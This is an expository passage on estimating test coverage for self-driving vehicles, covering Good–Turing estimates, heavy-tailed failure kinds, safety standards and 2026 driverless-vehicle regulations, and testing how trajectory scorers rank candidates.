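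Recorded traffic can provide some evidence about missing scenario types. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) add a hypothetical undiscovered type to the known ones and simulate how many random samples it takes to see every type at least once. With 15 known types and an undiscovered one that makes up 0.1% of traffic, 2,991 samples give a 95% chance of seeing them all, close to the 3,000 given by the 3/N rule. A type ten times rarer would require about 30,000 samples.

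The method allows for only one missing type. If 100 undiscovered types each made up 0.01% of traffic, 30,000 samples would miss about five of them on average. One of the city distributions that Hauer and colleagues invented already contained many rare types, so it needed 46,007 samples, while the others needed about 3,000. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) later used the same approach for motorway scenarios.

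The Good–Turing estimate avoids having to guess how many types are missing. If f₁ types appear exactly once in n randomly sampled scenes, the estimated chance that the next scene belongs to a new type is

U = f₁ / n.

If 40 types of scene each appear exactly once in 10,000 scenes, about 0.4% of future scenes will be of a type not yet in the catalogue. This estimate comes from treating one of the 10,000 scenes, chosen at random, as the next observation. Its type will be absent from the remaining scenes only if it is one of the 40 that appeared once.

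*STADS* (2018), which brought this method from ecology to software testing, cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n. For 10,000 scenes, this bound allows a typical error of up to one percentage point, more than twice the estimate in the example. The actual error is usually much smaller. If another 20 types in the example had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a typical error of about 0.09 percentage points.

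The estimate gives the probability of meeting a new type of scene, but not how dangerous that type would be. Suppose testing has shown that the vehicle fails in one in a million scenes of known types, but it fails in one in a thousand scenes of new types. The 0.4% of traffic outside the catalogue would then add 0.004 × 0.001, or four failures per million scenes, about four times as many as all the traffic the catalogue covers.

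*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has failed, U is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test fails, because a failure would be a new type of event. This bound is often weak for a vehicle. In the example it is 0.4%, whereas the 3/N rule gives 0.03% for 10,000 random scenes without a failure. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether to keep collecting scenes than for bounding the failure rate.

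Both methods describe only the traffic that testers sampled. Hauer and colleagues write that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains. The results also depend on how finely the testers divide scenes into types. If they count every combination of speed and distance as a separate type, nearly all types will appear only once and U will be close to 100%.

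### Why adversarial scenes cannot be used this way

The 3/N rule and the Good–Turing estimate require random samples of the traffic in question. An adversarial search chooses scenes because they are dangerous, and often uses each result to choose the next. The number of types that appear only once therefore depends mainly on the search program.

Corso and colleagues' pedestrian-crossing experiment shows how misleading a Good–Turing estimate can be. Their original search kept finding the same kind of failure. No kind appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind would be zero, yet the search found two more kinds once they rewarded variety. A search that avoided repeats could produce the opposite error, because if every failure it found were of a different kind, the estimate would be 100%.

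An adversarial search that runs 10,000 times without causing a crash does not show that crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, because the search may have overlooked a common danger. The crash rate could still be above 3/10,000, which would be the approximate 95% upper bound if the 10,000 scenarios had been sampled at random from that traffic. Importance sampling can correct for deliberate selection when the sampling probabilities are known, but a short test can still miss a whole kind of failure.

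Finding more faults may not make driving much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents as many failures as fixing a thousand 5,000-year bugs. An adversarial search that ignores probability could spend most of its effort on faults that rarely cause failures.

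Rare bugs matter in a large fleet. A bug that would make a single car fail once in 5,000 years of continuous driving would cause a failure every six months in a fleet of 10,000 cars driving continuously, and there might be thousands of such bugs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario testing nor driving random miles is always better.

### Heavy tails

Whether fixing failures one by one can make a vehicle safe depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The last row of the table applies the Good–Turing formula to his figures.

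| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in 1 billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Nearly all | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing all those seen | Very long, since almost none remain | 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | About 0% | 99% |

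According to the heavy-tail objection, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs would leave a vehicle almost as dangerous as before if the surprises it could meet came in 100,000 kinds. Koopman's position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make vehicles acceptably safe if real surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. He argues that vehicles must also detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation.

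One reply is that a repair may also prevent surprises that nobody has seen. A car that learns to brake for a sofa in the road should also brake for a wardrobe. If each of the thousand repairs also removed 50 related kinds of surprise, the number of surprises would fall by half. Koopman accepts that generalising from road data will help, but the table assumes no generalisation, so it illustrates a possible problem with testing rather than one observed on roads. Developers could show which case is closer to reality by publishing how many of their failures are repeats.

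Koopman also objects that simulation tests only what its designers have thought of. This is too strong for adversarial generators, which can find sequences of events that nobody specified, such as an unexpected way for a car to cut in. But they assemble those sequences from the road users and movements the simulator supports, so they cannot produce an encounter with a kangaroo if the simulator has no kangaroos.

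In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for such cases. Remote assistance could help a car that stops because it cannot interpret a construction site. It would help less when a scorer confidently ranks a dangerous trajectory above a safe one, because nothing would trigger a request for help, and a cut-in would leave no time for one.

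#### Does the shape of the tail matter?

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events among a vast number of variables, whether or not their distribution has a long tail. They support this with a theorem about training. Networks learn from a gradient averaged over a batch of scenes. If ordinary scenes contribute only noise to that average and dangerous scenes have probability 10⁻ʳ, then under a further assumption, including the ordinary scenes makes the variance of the estimate at least 10ʳ times larger than using the dangerous scenes alone. For a one-in-a-million event, the variance is at least a million times larger.

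This growth factor is one divided by the event's probability. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential in the rarity r, which is already a logarithm.

The argument also assumes that gradients are about as large in ordinary scenes as in dangerous ones. Liu and Feng expect this to hold mainly at the start of training. It fails in the earlier cut-in example, where ordinary scenes have zero gradient for the closeness weight. Those scenes add no noise, so the only difficulty is that useful scenes are scarce. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to concentrate on dangerous data, as dense reinforcement learning does, but the factor of a million is not a general measure of how much this helps.

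The shape of the tail matters for judging coverage. Surprises are equally rare in Koopman's two worlds, and a billion miles would measure their overall rate equally well in both. The worlds differ only in the number of kinds of surprise, which determines whether repairs work. Liu and Feng's other remedies, better generalisation and preventing dangerous situations from arising, would help in either world because they do not require engineers to see each kind first.

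### What standards and regulators require

Safety standards recognise the problem of unknown situations but don't provide a number that settles it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. *自动驾驶汽车的新兴安全挑战* (王, 邵 and colleagues, 2024) describes this as concerned with unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because the intended function, or its implementation, is inadequate. A scorer that misranks trajectories while all the hardware works correctly would be an example.

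The standard, usually abbreviated as SOTIF, asks developers to minimise the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The 2023 review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* found no automated method that could generate scenarios covering the real world completely, and no objective definition of which scenarios count as known. Without such a definition, a developer cannot measure how far the unknown set has shrunk.

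ISO 34502, also from 2022, provides a framework for evaluating safety through scenarios, and Kim and colleagues based their 32 vehicle behaviours on it. The standard gives developers a systematic starting list, but it still has the limits of a catalogue. Koopman originated UL 4600, which Embedded Online Conference's *Philip Koopman* dates to 2020. It centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A developer can use several kinds of evidence but has to explain why they are enough.

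In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards. The criticism is less fair to ISO 21448, which explicitly includes unknown hazards. However, a developer can demonstrate a remedy for a hazard only after someone has identified it.

More recently, a UN forum adopted binding rules on 24 June 2026, the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties. They must have audited safety processes, carry out credible testing and provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor vehicles in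 service, report on their performance and store driving data.

None of these duties requires a specific coverage percentage. An assessor has to judge whether the evidence is adequate, so two assessors could disagree about the same catalogue. Monitoring vehicles in service partly compensates for this because it can reveal kinds of failure that testing missed, but only after those failures have reached the road.

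The EU, China, the US, Britain, Canada and Japan wrote the regulation together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China is adding more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their operating area. China.org.cn's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) says the Chinese standard introduces standardised test scenarios to be used alongside other kinds of evidence.

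China issued that mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思：百亿英里仿真里程证明不了Robotaxi安全*. Standardised scenarios make manufacturers easier to compare, but manufacturers may tune their planners to a known test, which would make passing it weaker evidence of how those planners handle other situations.

### Sifakis's objection and the case for simulation

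肖's article is an interview with Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award. Sifakis argues that engineers need a coverage criterion to show that their tests include every possible dangerous situation. He says such criteria are well developed for traditional software, but nobody has established one for self-driving vehicles. Without one, in his view, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

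Sifakis also rejects claims of safety based on 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. By the 3/N rule, that record puts the accident rate in the simulated traffic below about 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below even the death rate in human driving. The bound would apply to real driving only if the simulated miles were a random sample of it, and simulated traffic may be far safer than real traffic, as it was with the bell-curve driver model described earlier. Sifakis wants developers to relate simulated miles to real ones and to state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration, which is a reasonable minimum.

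His broader claim is too strong. Coverage criteria do not show how much risk remains in ordinary software either, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a well-known problem in software engineering. A long enough record of real driving can also bound a failure rate without any list of situations. For deaths, this is difficult in practice because the record must cover hundreds of millions of miles and the software must stay much the same throughout.

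Sifakis favours testing each driving manoeuvre separately and then in combination. He estimates that there are about 15 manoeuvres, but 15 manoeuvres already make 3,375 ordered sequences of three, before considering what other road users do. He advises CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is taking a similar step-by-step approach, so he is not a neutral judge of this approach.

Developers answer that simulation is useful because they can concentrate it on risky situations. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, combines a probabilistic risk assessment with a tool called BreakPoint that searches for edge cases leading to collisions or other undesirable behaviour. Kodiak feeds the search results into the risk assessment and compares its output with human performance. This is a better argument than counting simulated miles, because it separates finding a failure from estimating how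 often it will happen.

Kodiak also says it can "precisely understand the key areas of risk". The method supports that claim only if the search has found all the important kinds of failure and the risk model has the right frequencies. Kodiak could test this by predicting the kinds and rates of close encounters on a new route and comparing them with what its trucks experience there. Close encounters are common enough to reveal a large error long before anyone could measure a death rate.

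### Coverage of rankings

None of these arguments directly shows whether a scorer ranks dangerous candidate trajectories below safe ones. Zhao and colleagues let assessors choose what counts as a failure, so testers can adapt the formula by setting I(x) to 1 whenever the scorer misranks the candidates in scene x. They would sample scenes at random from ordinary driving and simulate every candidate in each one.

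Many scenes cannot reveal a misranking because all their candidate trajectories are safe. Suppose 1% of 100,000 random scenes contain both a safe and a dangerous candidate. If the scorer ranked them correctly in all 1,000 of these scenes, its misranking rate in such scenes would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A scene with 32 safe and 32 dangerous candidates provides 1,024 pairs, but these are not independent trials, because one error in interpreting the scene could reverse hundreds of them together.

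Ang and colleagues came close to this procedure by simulating every candidate in the NAVSIM test scenes. But NAVSIM's designers filtered those scenes, so they are not a random sample of driving. The pairwise accuracy that Ang and colleagues measured therefore describes only the benchmark, and neither the 3/N rule nor Good–Turing can extend it to driving on real roads.

A catalogue for testing how a scorer ranks trajectories would also need different categories. Two cut-ins at the same speed belong together in a traffic catalogue, but they test the scorer differently if braking is safe in one and only steering is safe in the other. Useful categories would separate scenarios by why the dangerous trajectory is dangerous, which safe alternative is available, and how much progress that alternative gives up. A scorer trained on uneventful driving is most likely to fail where the safe choice is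 unusual and gives up much progress, so testers should check those categories first.

Rankings have one advantage over crash results, which is that the scores come with margins. The earlier reasoning about altered camera images also applies to moving a car. If a safe candidate leads a dangerous one by m, and moving the other car by one metre changes any candidate's score by at most L, the order cannot reverse for any shift smaller than

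m / (2L) metres.

With a margin of 0.10 and L = 0.05, one test would cover every position within a metre. A simulation that ends without a crash gives no such guarantee about neighbouring scenes. But for a large neural network, the value of L that engineers can prove is often so high that the guaranteed distance is tiny. The true order may also change within that distance, for example if the other car moves so close that braking would be too late.

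A test's value also depends on the system being tested. Hauer and colleagues describe a lane-change test in which one driving system leaves an unsafe gap, while a more cautious system never changes lanes and so passes without being tested. Likewise, one planner may face a difficult choice in a scene where another generates only safe candidate trajectories. Coverage of rankings would therefore apply to one generator paired with one scorer, and engineers would have to measure it again after changing either.
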